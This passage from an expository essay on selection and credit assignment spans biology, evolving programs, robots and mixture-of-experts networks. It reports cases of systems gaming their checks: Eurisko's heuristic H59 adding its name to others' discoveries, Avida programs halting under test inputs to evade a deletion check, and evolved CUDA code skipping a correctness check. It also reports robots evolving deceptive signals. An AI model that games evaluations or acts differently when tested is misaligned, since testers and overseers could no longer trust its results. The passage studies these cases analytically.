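The objection does matter in practice, because scoring groups works less well when the members of each group are not closely related. Muir and colleagues calculate that a breeder gets nearly the full benefit of group selection by giving the group's performance about 20% of the weight when the birds in a cage are half-siblings, but would need to give it about 80% when they are unrelated.

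### Why microbial communities are harder to breed

Caged hens don't raise chicks between rounds of selection, but bacteria in a tube go through many generations, and in each one the fastest growers become a larger share of the population.

*Simulations reveal challenges to artificial community selection and possible strategies for success* (Xie, Yuan and Shou, 2019) models artificial selection on communities of two species. Helpers digest farm waste and release a by-product that Manufacturers need for growth. Manufacturers divert a fraction f of their potential growth to making a useful product, such as a drug. In each cycle, 100 small communities grow for about six doublings, then the experimenter picks those with the most product and splits each into new communities.

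A Manufacturer that makes no product grows at its full potential rate. The community produces most when each Manufacturer diverts a fraction f = 0.41 of its potential growth to making product, which leaves it growing at 59% of that rate. If a non-producer doubles six times in a cycle, such a producer doubles only about 3.5 times, so the ratio of non-producers to producers rises more than fivefold before the experimenter measures anything. Mutation also keeps supplying new non-producers. When Xie and colleagues picked communities at random, production fell to zero.

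Picking the most productive communities prevented the collapse, but production barely improved because of chance differences in the starting mixtures. A pipette meant to transfer 100 cells may deliver anywhere from 70 to 130, and a community that starts with more cells, or with more Helpers, makes more product regardless of its genes. In one cycle that Xie and colleagues examined, the winning community had started with a below-median f. The experimenter intended to select generous Manufacturers but mostly selected lucky starting mixtures, which the next generation doesn't inherit.

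When the simulated experimenter gave every new community exactly the same amount of each species, f rose almost to its best value. When the experimenter bred from the top ten communities instead of the top one or two, production improved somewhat even with the pipette, because unlucky communities with good genes could still be chosen.

In another version, Helpers could evolve to outgrow Manufacturers. When selection on whole communities was poor, they did, and Manufacturers nearly vanished. When it was effective, it kept Helpers growing well below the fastest rate they could have evolved, because communities with fast-growing Helpers made little product and left no successors.

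Selecting whole groups can also fail outright. In *The success of artificial selection for collective composition*, Lee, Shou and Park (2025) modelled groups of slow-growing and fast-growing cells, in which the experimenter always bred from the group closest to a target mixture. With 1,000 cells in each new group and a 6% growth advantage for the fast cells, the experimenter could not reach a half-and-half mixture from any starting point, and the fast cells settled at about 70%. The fast cells' advantage changes a group's make-up most when both types are common, as the Price equation also implies, since its covariance contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the fast cells' share of the group. With 700 cells or fewer in each new group, chance made the groups different enough for the experimenter to reach any target. Raising the number of groups helped only a little.

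Experiments with real microbes have had modest success. In *Artificial selection improves pollutant degradation by bacterial communities*, Arias-Sánchez, Vessman and colleagues (2024) started with 29 communities, each containing four of eleven species that live in industrial metalworking fluid, a pollutant. Every round, they took apart the ten communities that broke down the most fluid and built 29 new ones from them, sometimes swapping one species for another. Each new community started with equal amounts of its four species, so a species that had outgrown the others did not start the next round with a larger share.

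After 18 rounds, the five best communities broke down 73% of the fluid, compared with 62% at the start and 63% in a control that chose communities at random. Few species had changed measurably, so the improvement came mostly from better combinations of species. One species that was common in the winning communities seemed to contribute nothing, and in follow-up tests it made degradation worse or less reliable. It survived because the other species in its communities performed well, just as a parasitic rule can survive inside a good set of rules.

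*The effectiveness of artificial microbial community selection* pooled thirteen experiments. Eight showed a positive effect, but the average wasn't significantly different from zero. The sample was small, the methods varied a lot, and several of the studies the paper discusses had no proper control in which communities were chosen at random. Timing alone can reverse the outcome. In an experiment on microbes that digest chitin, the material of crab shells, *Understanding microbial community dynamics to improve optimal microbiome selection* found that researchers had to transfer communities at the peak of digestion. If they waited, species that lived off the digesters' products took over.

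Keeping groups separate also helps cooperation. *Population dynamics of microbial cross-feeding are determined by co-localization probabilities* describes two strains of bacteria that feed each other and a third, the cheater, that eats the food and provides none in return. Researchers grew the mixture in tiny separate droplets, pooled it and divided it again. The cooperating strains increased their share because cheaters could grow only in droplets that also held cooperators. Separating the cells was enough to favor cooperation, without anyone scoring the droplets.

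### How a gene can spread while harming its carrier

The same conflict occurs inside a single animal. A *segregation distorter* is a stretch of DNA that gives itself a better than even chance of being passed on. An example is the t-allele in house mice, which biologists now call the t haplotype because it is a block of many linked genes on chromosome 17.

The process resembles giving everyone a poison and only some people the antidote.

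1. A male with one t chromosome and one ordinary chromosome makes equal numbers of sperm with each.
2. Several genes on the t chromosome, called distorters, make products that reach all the developing sperm. These products overstimulate a signalling pathway that controls the sperm's tail, so the sperm swim badly.
3. Another gene on the t chromosome, the responder, makes an altered enzyme that counteracts the overstimulation. This enzyme stays inside the sperm that carry the gene.
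4. Sperm with the t chromosome therefore swim almost normally, while the others fall behind, and t sperm fertilise most of the eggs.

Bernhard Herrmann and colleagues identified the responder in 1999. The system works only if the distorter and responder are inherited together, since a distorter would disable any sperm that carried it without the responder's protection. Chromosomes usually exchange segments when sperm form, but large sections of the t chromosome run in reverse order, which mostly prevents such exchange with an ordinary chromosome.

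The advantage can outweigh a lot of harm to carriers. Suppose a male carrier passes t to 90% of his young instead of 50%, and a female carrier passes it to the usual half. Averaged over the sexes, a rare copy of t gets 1.4 times the normal number of descendants. It would still spread if carriers of both sexes had up to 28% fewer young than other mice. As t becomes common, more mice inherit two copies. Males with two copies are sterile, and many versions of t kill any embryo that has two.

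The t haplotype is a good test of how much we can conclude from selection. It is a piece of DNA that doesn't represent sperm, eggs or descendants, but it behaves as if it wanted to be in the next generation. Impairing rival sperm is a function of its distorters even on a strict historical definition. If researchers put the distorters into a male without the responder, the distorters still impair his sperm, although this no longer helps them.

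### The parliament of genes

Most of a mouse's genes lie on chromosomes other than the one that carries t. They are not passed on more often when t sperm fertilize more eggs, and they are passed on less often when a carrier has fewer young. In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament in which a few members may pursue their own interests until the rest combine to stop them. This can happen without planning or negotiation, because a mutation elsewhere in the genome that blocks the distorter restores its carrier's fertility and can therefore spread. Such mutations have many places to arise, since the rest of the genome is much larger than the distorter.

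Thomas Scott and Stuart West examined when this works in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (2019), a set of mathematical models and simulations. A simplified calculation gives the main idea. Suppose a distorter is present in a fraction h of individuals and reduces their success by c, and a suppressor on another chromosome removes that harm but costs its own carriers s. The suppressor is useful only when it shares a body with the distorter, so it spreads roughly when

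h·c > s

If half the population carries a distorter that reduces its carriers' fitness by 10%, a suppressor that itself reduces fitness by 1% will spread, because it prevents an average loss of 5%. If the distorter reduces fitness by only 1%, the same suppressor prevents an average loss of only 0.5% and does not spread. So genes that distort a little can escape suppression, but they also do little damage.

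Scott and West add that selection tends to make distorters stronger, because a stronger distorter usually beats a weaker one. Stronger distorters harm their carriers more, which gives suppressors a larger advantage. They found that the majority of the genome generally prevailed over small groups of cooperating distorters, and concluded that even considerable conflict among genes will often have little effect on the whole organism. This gives some support for treating animals as if they had a single purpose, in Okasha's sense, although the result comes from models and depends on suppressing mutations being possible.

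Wild populations fit this picture only partly. The t haplotype still circulates among house mice. It is uncommon in many populations, which makes h small and a suppressor less useful. By contrast, some populations of the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* carry distorters that would make males father mostly daughters, but they also carry suppressors that cancel the distorters, so they have normal numbers of sons and daughters. Researchers found the distorters only by crossing these flies with others that lacked the suppressors, which produced mostly female offspring.

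## Experiments with evolving programs and robots

In a computer program, researchers can read the rule for copying or crediting parts in the code, and they can stop the run to see what the successful part did. A breeder who scores a whole cage of hens, by contrast, has to work out which of the birds' traits raised the score.

### A rule in Eurisko that credited itself

Douglas Lenat conceived Eurisko, a program for making discoveries, in 1976 and developed it at Stanford. It applied heuristics, rules of thumb such as "if an operator has often succeeded, try to generalise it", and used some of them to write others. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that it designed the fleets that won a national wargame tournament in 1981 and 1982, although nobody on the project had played the game before the first win.

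Each heuristic had a score called Worth, up to 1000, which was meant to reflect how useful it had been. Other things being equal, Eurisko preferred heuristics with a higher Worth. It also recorded who or what had created each concept. At first these records all listed Lenat, but they increasingly listed heuristics, according to George Johnson's report for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*.

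One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat's team examined it and couldn't see what was so good about it. After monitoring it for a while, they found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent, because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add to it. He eventually set aside a small core of code that the rest of the program couldn't modify.

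H59 gained influence because it added its name to the list of discoverers, so there is a good case that adding its name was its function. Nothing in Lenat's account suggests that it pursued Worth as a goal. If Lenat had moved the list, H59 would presumably have kept writing its name in the old place.

Another of Eurisko's heuristics was to delete all heuristics written by the machine, on the grounds that they were terrible. Eurisko happened to delete that heuristic among the first, which solved the problem. So the program could write rules that caused their own deletion as well as rules that promoted themselves. Even if both kinds arise equally often, a program that has been running for a while should contain more self-promoting rules.

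### Rules that pay one another

Holland's learning classifier systems had a more careful method of crediting rules. In a 1985 paper in the *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications*, which John Grefenstette edited, Holland describes it as an economy of middlemen. Each rule has a strength s, which works like capital. When a rule's conditions are met, it bids for the right to act, and the bid is

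b = c·r·s

where r measures how specific the rule's conditions are and c is a small constant such as 1/8. The highest bidders act. A winner pays its bid to the rules whose messages met its conditions, in equal shares, and on the next step it may collect payments from rules that its own message has helped. Rules that are active when the outside world delivers a reward share that too. Holland called the method the *bucket brigade*, because credit passes backwards along the chain from rule to rule.

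Holland thought this would usually ruin parasites. Suppose rule C earns a reward only after another rule has put the environment into the right state. A parasite sends C the right message without doing that. C then usually fails to act, so the parasite has paid for its own turn and gets nothing back. But Holland set aside what he called a more interesting case, in which the parasite and the useful rule are active at the same time.

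Under the bidding formula, a rule's strength settles where its bid equals its income. If every rule bids a tenth of its strength and C earns 100 each time it acts, C settles at a strength of 1,000 and passes on 100. If one useful rule sets things up for C, it receives the full 100 and also settles at 1,000. If a parasite always sends its message at the same moment, the two rules receive 50 each and settle at 500. The parasite is then as strong as the useful rule, which has become more likely to lose an auction to another rule.

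A less exotic problem did more damage in practice. An *over-general* rule is one that applies in too many situations, so that it is right in some of them and wrong in others. Bull and Hurst, in *ZCS Redux* (2002), analyse a task with two inputs and two possible actions:

| Input | Payoff for action 0 | Payoff for action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3000 | 1000 |
| 1 | 8 | 1000 |

The right policy is to answer 0 to input 0 and 1 to input 1. A rule that always answers 0 gets a reward of 3000 on input 0 and 8 on input 1, an average of 1504 when the two inputs are equally frequent. The correct rule for input 1 gets 1000. If rules compete individually on average reward, the over-general rule gets more copies than the correct rule for input 1, even though it answers that input wrongly.

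Scoring whole sets of rules removes the problem in this task. It changes only which unit receives the credit and leaves the payoffs the same. A set that contains both correct rules averages 2000, while a set that answers 0 to everything still averages 1504.

A system that scores single rules can do better if the rules share payoffs. In Bull and Hurst's simplest simulation, the rule that earns 3000 took over all 400 places, leaving no rule for input 1. They then divided each payoff among all the rules that had recommended the action. Suppose that 300 rules answer 0 to input 0, including ten over-general ones, and that 100 rules answer 1 to input 1. Each correct rule then receives 10. An over-general rule receives 10 on input 0 but only 0.8 on input 1, an average of 5.4, so it declines. With sharing, their simulated system kept rules for both inputs and answered both correctly on average.

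However, whether this remedy works depends on the size of the payoffs and the learning rate. If the payoff of 8 were raised to 800, the ten over-general rules in this example would average 45 each and multiply. In the same simple simulation with a payoff of 800, the over-general rule ended up with more copies than any correct rule for input 1. In a fuller simulation, where rules updated their scores gradually, the correct rules prevailed at a learning rate of 0.2 but the over-general rule prevailed at 0.8, so an engineer could not have predicted from the payoffs alone which rule would spread.

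In 1995, Stewart Wilson changed the selection criterion in XCS, a system that Bull describes in *Learning Classifier Systems*. XCS favours rules that accurately predict their payoff, whatever its size. The over-general rule would predict a payoff of 1504 and be wrong by 1496 every time. A rule that answers 0 to input 1 and predicts a payoff of 8 would be perfectly accurate. XCS can keep this rule despite its low payoff because the system selects rules for accuracy and separately chooses actions with high predicted payoffs.

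Kovacs (2004), in *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems*, calls strong over-general rules the Achilles' heel of systems that score rules by payoff. These rules depend on payoffs being uneven across situations, which Kovacs notes is normal in any non-trivial task with several steps. XCS scores rules by a different criterion and has a different weakness. Kovacs shows how to build tasks that defeat it by making payoffs more variable in some situations than in others.

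### When the last step gets most of the credit

Another difficulty is that, in tasks with several steps, an essential rule can receive very little reward. Cliff and Ross (1995), in *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS*, tested a classifier system that controlled a simulated creature in a winding corridor with food at one end. They expected the task to be trivial because each cell looks different and has only one correct move, but the system couldn't learn it reliably.

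The creature started each trial in a random cell and had to pass through every cell between it and the food. In a corridor of 14 cells, it visited the last cell 14 times as often as the first, even if it always moved correctly. The bucket brigade also multiplied the reward by 0.71 for each step back from the food. After 13 steps, about 1.2% was left, so rules for the last cell received around 85 times as much as rules for the first. The system copied the rules for the last cell and made room by deleting weak rules for cells far from the food. It then had to relearn what to do in those cells.

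In corridors of more than 11 cells, the system at its worst did worse than random wandering. In one run on a 13-cell corridor, it stayed that bad for about 500 trials after it had already learned the route. Crowding out explains how the system can fail suddenly, but Cliff and Ross thought that conflicts between over-general rules did more to make failures last.

Wilson and David Goldberg had warned of weak early rules in 1989 and suggested linking rules so that they succeed or fail together. *A corporate classifier system*, by Tomlinson and Bull, describes such a system. Linked rules form a "corporation", which can control the system for several steps in a row. This is a compromise between crediting single rules and crediting whole sets. But Bull and Hurst later got optimal performance from the simpler system in the same kind of corridor by choosing better settings. The earlier failure came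 from particular numbers in the crediting rule, so it does not show that single-rule credit can never support a long chain.

### Why evolved programs fill up with useless code

In *genetic programming*, a computer evolves programs. It scores them on a task, picks the better ones as parents and makes new programs by *crossover*, which replaces a random piece of one parent with a random piece of another. Researchers noticed early on that the programs keep getting longer after they have stopped getting better. Much of the extra code does nothing, as in x + 0 × (a very long expression).

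Useless code doesn't raise a program's score. McPhee and Miller (1995), in *Accurate Replication in Genetic Programming*, proposed that selection favours it because it protects the working code around it. Crossover cuts programs at random points, and a cut in useless code does no harm.

Two programs with the same score might each have 20 working instructions, while one also has 20 useless instructions and the other has 80. If a cut in the working part always ruins a program, half of the first program's offspring still work, compared with 80% of the second's. If those proportions stay the same, after five generations the second program has about ten times as many working descendants ((0.8/0.5)⁵ ≈ 10.5). In terms of the Price equation, the two programs leave equal numbers of copies, but the second program's copies more often keep what made their parent successful.

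Some designers have used this protection deliberately. When they delete unused rules from an evolving set, they leave a few so that cuts fall on those instead of on the rules in use.

There are at least two other explanations of the growth. Terence Soule and James Foster pointed to a *removal bias*. Crossover leaves a program working only if the piece it removes fits inside the useless region, so that piece tends to be small. The replacement can be any size, so surviving offspring are longer than their parents on average, even if length offers no protection. The other explanation is that many more long programs than short ones produce any given behaviour, so a search that wanders among equally good programs will usually move towards long ones.

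Langdon, in *Size Fair and Homologous Tree Genetic Programming Crossovers* (1999), tested versions of crossover that choose the replacement piece more carefully, including one that keeps it close in size to the piece removed. Programs grew considerably less and performed no worse. This is strong evidence that the recombination rule causes much of the growth and that the programs didn't need the extra code for their task. It is weaker evidence for which explanation is right, since limiting the size of replacements would also slow random drift in program size.

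The programs would look the same under either explanation, but whether their useless code has a function depends on which one is correct. If McPhee and Miller are right, the code is there because it protected the programs that carried it, so on the etiological account its function is protection. The code is a by-product with no function if removal bias fully explains why it accumulates.

### Programs that copy themselves

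In 1990, the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a system that evolves programs without scoring them. It is a block of computer memory full of short programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors. A scheduler gives each program processor time in turn. When memory fills up, another routine removes programs, mostly the oldest ones and those that make errors.

Ray started with a single program of 80 instructions. Programs of 45 instructions soon appeared and multiplied. They had lost their copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. Ray confirmed that they were parasites by testing them alone, where they couldn't reproduce. A change to a single instruction produced the first parasite by making the original program treat a point in its middle as its end and copy only its first 45 instructions.

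Hosts that resisted the parasites appeared next, followed by what Ray called hyper-parasites. When a parasite tried to run a hyper-parasite's copying code, that code used the parasite's processor time to make more hyper-parasites. Some later programs could reproduce only next to others of their kind, and cheats 27 instructions long then invaded them.

The scheduler in Tierra is part of its selection criterion, even though Ray never wrote a fitness function. If every program gets the same amount of processor time per turn, short programs finish copying themselves sooner and spread. Ray could remove this advantage by giving programs time in proportion to their length, or reverse it by giving long programs more than a proportional share. A designer who specifies no objective still specifies how the system shares out time and memory, and the programs evolve to suit those rules.

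Avida, a later system of the same kind, does reward specific achievements. It gives more processor time to programs that perform certain calculations, so they multiply faster. The best-known story about Avida appears in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection by Joel Lehman and many colleagues of first-hand accounts from people who work with evolving programs.

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to study how programs cope with high mutation rates without letting them also evolve to multiply faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, ran the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates levelled off for a while, then rose again. Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when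 they received those inputs, so they passed the test and multiplied quickly outside it.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one. The programs evolved to perform the rewarded calculations only some of the time, using the random inputs to determine when. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could speed up later. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking how fast each program copied itself in the main environment and deleting any that was faster than its ancestors.

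The programs were short lists of instructions, with no model of a tester or of being deleted, so they were not deliberately hiding from Ofria. Mutation produced some programs that halted on particular inputs, and the test deleted programs that didn't. Their lack of intent makes little difference to anyone who relies on testing, because a test that decides which components survive is part of the selection criterion and favours whatever passes it.

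### What the anecdotes leave out

H59 and Ofria's programs are famous because they are surprising. Lenat gives one example each of two kinds of strange bug but doesn't count the heuristics that gained Worth by being useful. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* collects researchers' stories of evolution subverting their intentions or exposing errors in their code, so it excludes runs in which programs evolved roughly as planned. Ofria's story would be equally memorable whether such things happened in one experiment in ten or one in ten thousand, so it doesn't show how common they are.

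Other biases lead to underreporting. Lehman and colleagues say that these stories rarely fit the standard scientific narrative and have mostly circulated among practitioners, so journals probably contain too few of them. People are also more likely to notice extreme exploits. H59 attracted attention because it scored 999, but a heuristic that had added its name to only one discovery in twenty might have stayed in Eurisko permanently.

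The anecdotes are good evidence that such things can happen, and often of how they happen, since researchers could inspect the code. But because the stories were volunteered, we can't use them to estimate how often such things happen. The collection's suggestion that evolutionary surprise may be a universal property of complex evolving systems also goes well beyond this evidence. To measure rates, or the effect of changing the unit of selection, we need experiments in which researchers decided in advance what to vary and reported every run.

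### Robots among clones and strangers

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Dario Floreano, Sara Mitri, Stéphane Magnenat and Laurent Keller had robots forage in an arena with one food source and one poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Robots gained points for time spent at the food and lost points for time at the poison. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see, but it neither gained nor lost points for doing so.

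A small neural network controlled each robot, and the robot's genome, a string of bits, set the network's weights. The researchers evolved 100 colonies of ten robots in simulation for 500 generations. They varied whether the robots in a colony were clones or unrelated, and whether the algorithm bred from the best-scoring individual robots or the best-scoring colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times, and also ran controls in which the robots had no blue light.

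When colony-mates were clones and whole colonies were selected, the robots readily evolved useful signals. In some runs they lit up near the food, which attracted other robots, and in others they lit up near the poison, which repelled them. Signalling at the food worked better, but colonies that had evolved to signal at the poison tended to keep doing so, because a robot that changed its signal would have misled colony-mates that still responded in the old way.

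Deception evolved when the robots were unrelated and the algorithm selected individuals. These robots tended to light up away from the food. In 17 of the 20 runs, robots were still attracted to blue light, so the signals drew rivals to the wrong place. Colonies in this condition did worse than colonies that couldn't signal.

The robots kept following blue light even when it was misleading. According to the researchers, robots flashed at random early in evolution, and because they gathered at the food, there was more blue light there. Following blue light therefore helped robots find food, and exploiting the followers became advantageous only later.

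Either change alone prevented deception. A robot that misleads a clone lowers the score of its own genome, and under colony selection, misleading a colony-mate lowers the score that determines the robot's own reproduction. Muir's quail showed the same pattern when caged with relatives. The robot experiment gives cleaner evidence because the researchers knew every robot's relatedness exactly and could start each condition from random genomes.

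In a 2009 follow-up, Mitri, Floreano and Keller removed the poison and let robots compete for space at a single food source. The robots soon evolved to give off less light near the food, which hid the food from rivals, but they never stopped completely. As the light became less informative, other robots relied on it less, so suppressing it further brought less benefit. Selection can thus weaken the incentive it acts on and leave a mixture of behaviours that an observer might mistake for indifference.

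Colony scoring isn't best for every task, because the best combination of genomes and scoring depends on how much cooperation the task needs. *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (2009), by Markus Waibel, Keller and Floreano, compared the same four combinations on several foraging tasks. In some, a robot could carry objects alone. Others required help, which sometimes lowered the helper's own score. Mixing genomes and scoring individuals worked better when robots could work alone, while teams of clones did best when helping lowered the helper's score.

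Part of the reason is that a mixed team's average score is a noisy measure of what each robot contributes. In a team of ten, an improvement worth 10 points to one robot adds only 1 point to the average, and chance variation in the other nine scores can easily hide it. Individual scores show clearly which robot improved, but selecting on them also rewards any robot that raises its score at the others' expense. This is harmless only if the task offers no way to do that. A team of clones avoids the trade-off because every member has the same genome, so the team's score is an average of ten tests of it. The drawback is that each team tests one genome instead of ten.

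The same group later measured how closely related robots must be for sharing to evolve. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011), groups of eight robots pushed food items to a wall, and a robot could keep the points for an item or give them to the rest of its group. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit. Sharing evolved when relatedness exceeded the ratio of cost to benefit, as Hamilton's rule predicts. The robots' genes interacted in complicated ways, so the experiment tested the rule under more demanding conditions than the simple models behind it assume.

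These experiments show that changing who gets the credit changes which behaviour spreads, even when the robots, the arena and the points stay the same. They don't settle whether a deceptive robot has a goal. Its network has a few dozen connections from sensors to wheels and lamp, and doesn't represent other robots' beliefs. "Deception" here means that the robot's signals cause others to act in its interests and against their own.

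### Language models as a source of variation

In most of the systems above, new variants came from random changes, nearly all of which are useless. Since about 2022, researchers have used language models to propose the changes. The model is given some of the best programs so far and writes a new one, an automatic evaluator scores it, and high-scoring programs go into later prompts. Programs are still selected for whatever the evaluator measures, but far more of the variants work.

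Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), used this method to find new constructions in mathematics. When it chooses among programs with the same scores, it favours shorter ones, which discourages useless code. It also keeps several separate populations, periodically empties the half whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each of those with a program from a surviving population. Whether a population survives therefore depends on its best program, however poor the rest are.

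Evolved programs still tend to exploit their evaluator when language models write the variants. In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to evolve code for graphics processors, and claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers soon found that one of the headline results ran about three times slower than the ordinary code. Sakana then reported that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check by reusing memory that held an earlier result.

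*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), by Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, describes the use of AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, on 67 mathematical problems. Tao wrote that it took a lot of human effort to design evaluators that the system couldn't exploit. One method was to replace ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, with exact arithmetic, so that a program could no longer raise its score through rounding errors. Where a measurement remained uncertain, the researchers scored the program on the worst value that measurement could have.

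## Studies of parts inside trained neural networks

AlphaEvolve keeps some programs and discards others, whereas training a neural network updates the whole of a single network at every step. It is therefore much less clear that any part of the network has its own selection criterion.

### One loss for every weight

The main reason for doubt is backpropagation. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of learning methods, points out that standard deep learning still sends the error back through the entire network. Each weight then changes according to its effect on a loss shared by the whole network. Holland's parasites prospered because each rule kept its own balance of credit, which weights do not have.

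This argument is sound, but it leaves two gaps. Several parts may be able to do the same job equally well, and the loss alone doesn't determine which one does it. Some designs also keep the error signal from reaching some parts. Most of the evidence for selection inside networks comes from these two situations.

### Modules that learn from a common reward

Even modules that learn separately needn't come into conflict. A *coagent* (short for conjugate agent) is a module that picks its output at random, using probabilities it has learned, and treats the rest of the network as part of its environment. In 2011 Thomas, in *Policy Gradient Coagent Networks*, gave each module an update that needs only its input, its output and an error signal broadcast to all of them. For a single decision that earns a reward G, the simplest version is

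change in θᵢ = α·G·∂ln πᵢ/∂θᵢ

where θᵢ are the module's settings, πᵢ is the probability it gave to the output it picked, and α is the step size.

In *Asynchronous Coagent Networks*, Kostas, Nota and Thomas (2019) proved that these separate updates together follow, on average, the slope of the whole network's expected reward. The probability of a set of choices inside the network is the product of the modules' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per module. Changing one module's settings, with all choices held fixed, affects only that module's term. Each module can therefore compute its share of the slope without information about what the others are doing.

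Under this rule, an idle module's average change is zero, although each update still shifts it at random. If the module outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the network receives a reward of 1 either way, the module's usual setting moves up by α/2 after one output and down by α/2 after the other.

The theorem requires every module to receive the same reward and to have unbiased updates. The 2019 version also requires that modules share no settings. An earlier proof by Thomas and Barto covered only two modules and didn't show that the environment it defined was the one a module faces.

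Following the gradient doesn't guarantee the best result. Suppose two modules each output red or blue, and the network gets a reward of 2 if both output blue, 1 if both output red and 0 otherwise. If each module currently outputs blue 20% of the time, a module's blue output brings an average reward of 0.4 and its red output brings 0.8. Training therefore moves both modules toward red, and the network gets stuck at a reward of 1 when it could have reached 2.

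The practical difficulty is noise, because each module's update depends on a reward that mostly reflects what the other modules did. In *Coagent Networks* (2023), Kostas, Jordan and colleagues extended the theorem to modules that share settings and run at different speeds. They also trained a large network without backpropagation to control a simulated walking robot. The network learned reasonably well, though not as well as the best methods.

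A module that learns only from its own reward can also serve the whole network, as long as every module gets the same reward. Modules can diverge only if some of them get a reward or a chance to learn that others don't.

### How a router leaves some experts untrained

Mixture-of-experts models, which include many large language models, give some modules more chances to learn than others. For each *token* (a word or piece of a word), a small part called the router scores a set of subnetworks called *experts*, and only the few with the highest scores process it. Kimi K2, an example in Li's *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), has 384 experts and uses eight for each token. The model has about a trillion parameters but uses only 33 billion at a time.

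The layer's output is a weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs, and every other expert has a weight of zero. So when the router does not choose an expert for a token, the prediction error from that token changes neither the expert nor the router's weights for it (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026, *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*).

The router and experts in a mixture-of-experts network can form a feedback loop. The experts start with random weights, so some happen to receive more tokens than others. Those experts get more training and improve. Because the router is trained to reduce the same loss, it then scores them higher and sends them even more tokens. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) reports that the router settled on the same few experts for this reason. *Robust Experts* (2025) calls the rarely chosen experts "dying experts".

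The experts still share a loss, and an expert that made predictions worse would lose its place if a better one were available. But experts are selected for being better now than alternatives that have had little training, so an expert with a small early lead can keep out one that would have become better with equal training. Experts also compete for a limited number of places per token, so they meet Garson's condition of a common resource more clearly than most parts of a network do.

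The loop doesn't even need a difference in quality. Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, models two experts whose scores rise whenever the router picks them, however well they perform, and otherwise decay. If y is the gap between their scores,

dy/dt = a·tanh(y/2T) − γ·y

where a is the strength of reinforcement, γ is the rate of decay and T sets how random the choice is. An even split is stable until a exceeds 2γT. With γ at 0.1 and T at 1, the threshold is 0.2. At a = 0.19 any gap closes, while at a = 0.3 one expert ends up with 93% of the tokens. Above the threshold, a small bias can decide which expert wins, and removing the bias afterwards doesn't restore the balance.

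An expert that has fallen behind also recovers slowly, even when the error signal favours it. In *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026) trace this to the same extra factor that separates policy gradients from the replicator equation. In their two-expert case, under a steady advantage, an expert that starts with 0.1% of the routing probability takes about nine times as long to reach 50% as one that starts with 1%. Under the replicator equation it would take only 1.5 times as long. They also prove, for a simplified model with trainable experts, that no expert's probability stays at zero in the long run, though training may end before an expert recovers.

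### Balancing the experts

Engineers counter the loop by adding a pressure against popularity. The usual method is an extra term in the loss,

n·Σ fᵢ·Pᵢ

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that expert i receives and Pᵢ is its average routing probability. With four experts, the term is 1 when they share the work equally and 4 when one does everything. A weak penalty may not be enough. In one of Kiselev's small experiments, low settings barely affected a router that had collapsed onto one expert. Past a certain strength, both the imbalance and the prediction error fell. Too strong a penalty can hurt, however, because it may conflict with specialisation, as *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) warns.

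A newer method adds a bias to each expert's score when the router chooses, without changing the loss. After every batch, it raises the bias for underused experts and lowers it for overused ones.

Ahrac and colleagues compared these methods in models with about a billion parameters. They showed that training changes a chosen expert's input weights and the router's weights for that expert along the same direction, so the two grow to match. The extra loss term disturbs this match because it adjusts the router's weights for every expert on every token. In the three layers they examined, it made the router's weights for different experts much more alike. Their average similarity was 0.57 to 0.63, compared with 0.13 to 0.32 under the bias method, on a scale where 1 means pointing the same way.

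The experiments also included a router with no learned weights, which sends each token to the experts that have processed the most similar tokens before. Perplexity in the table measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Method | Busiest expert's excess over the average load | Perplexity in training |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loss term | 53% | 15.09 |
| Bias, plus a loss term for each sequence | 10% | 15.03 |
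| Bias alone | 8% | 15.01 |
| Similarity to past tokens, with bias | 4% | 15.40 |

The model whose router spread the load most evenly across the experts predicted text worst, though by a small margin. The comparison covers only one model size and design. Li adds that an even load is good for the hardware but isn't evidence that the experts have specialised usefully.

Developers haven't settled on one method. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (January 2026) described the bias method as a popular replacement for the loss term, while *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (May 2026) called the loss term the dominant approach for large models. DeepSeek-V3 uses both, applying the loss term to each sequence.

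These remedies all change which experts learn, without requiring any expert to represent how often it is used. The evidence supports the claim that experts are selected, and arguably that they have functions, but not that they have goals.

### Dropout and genes that mix well

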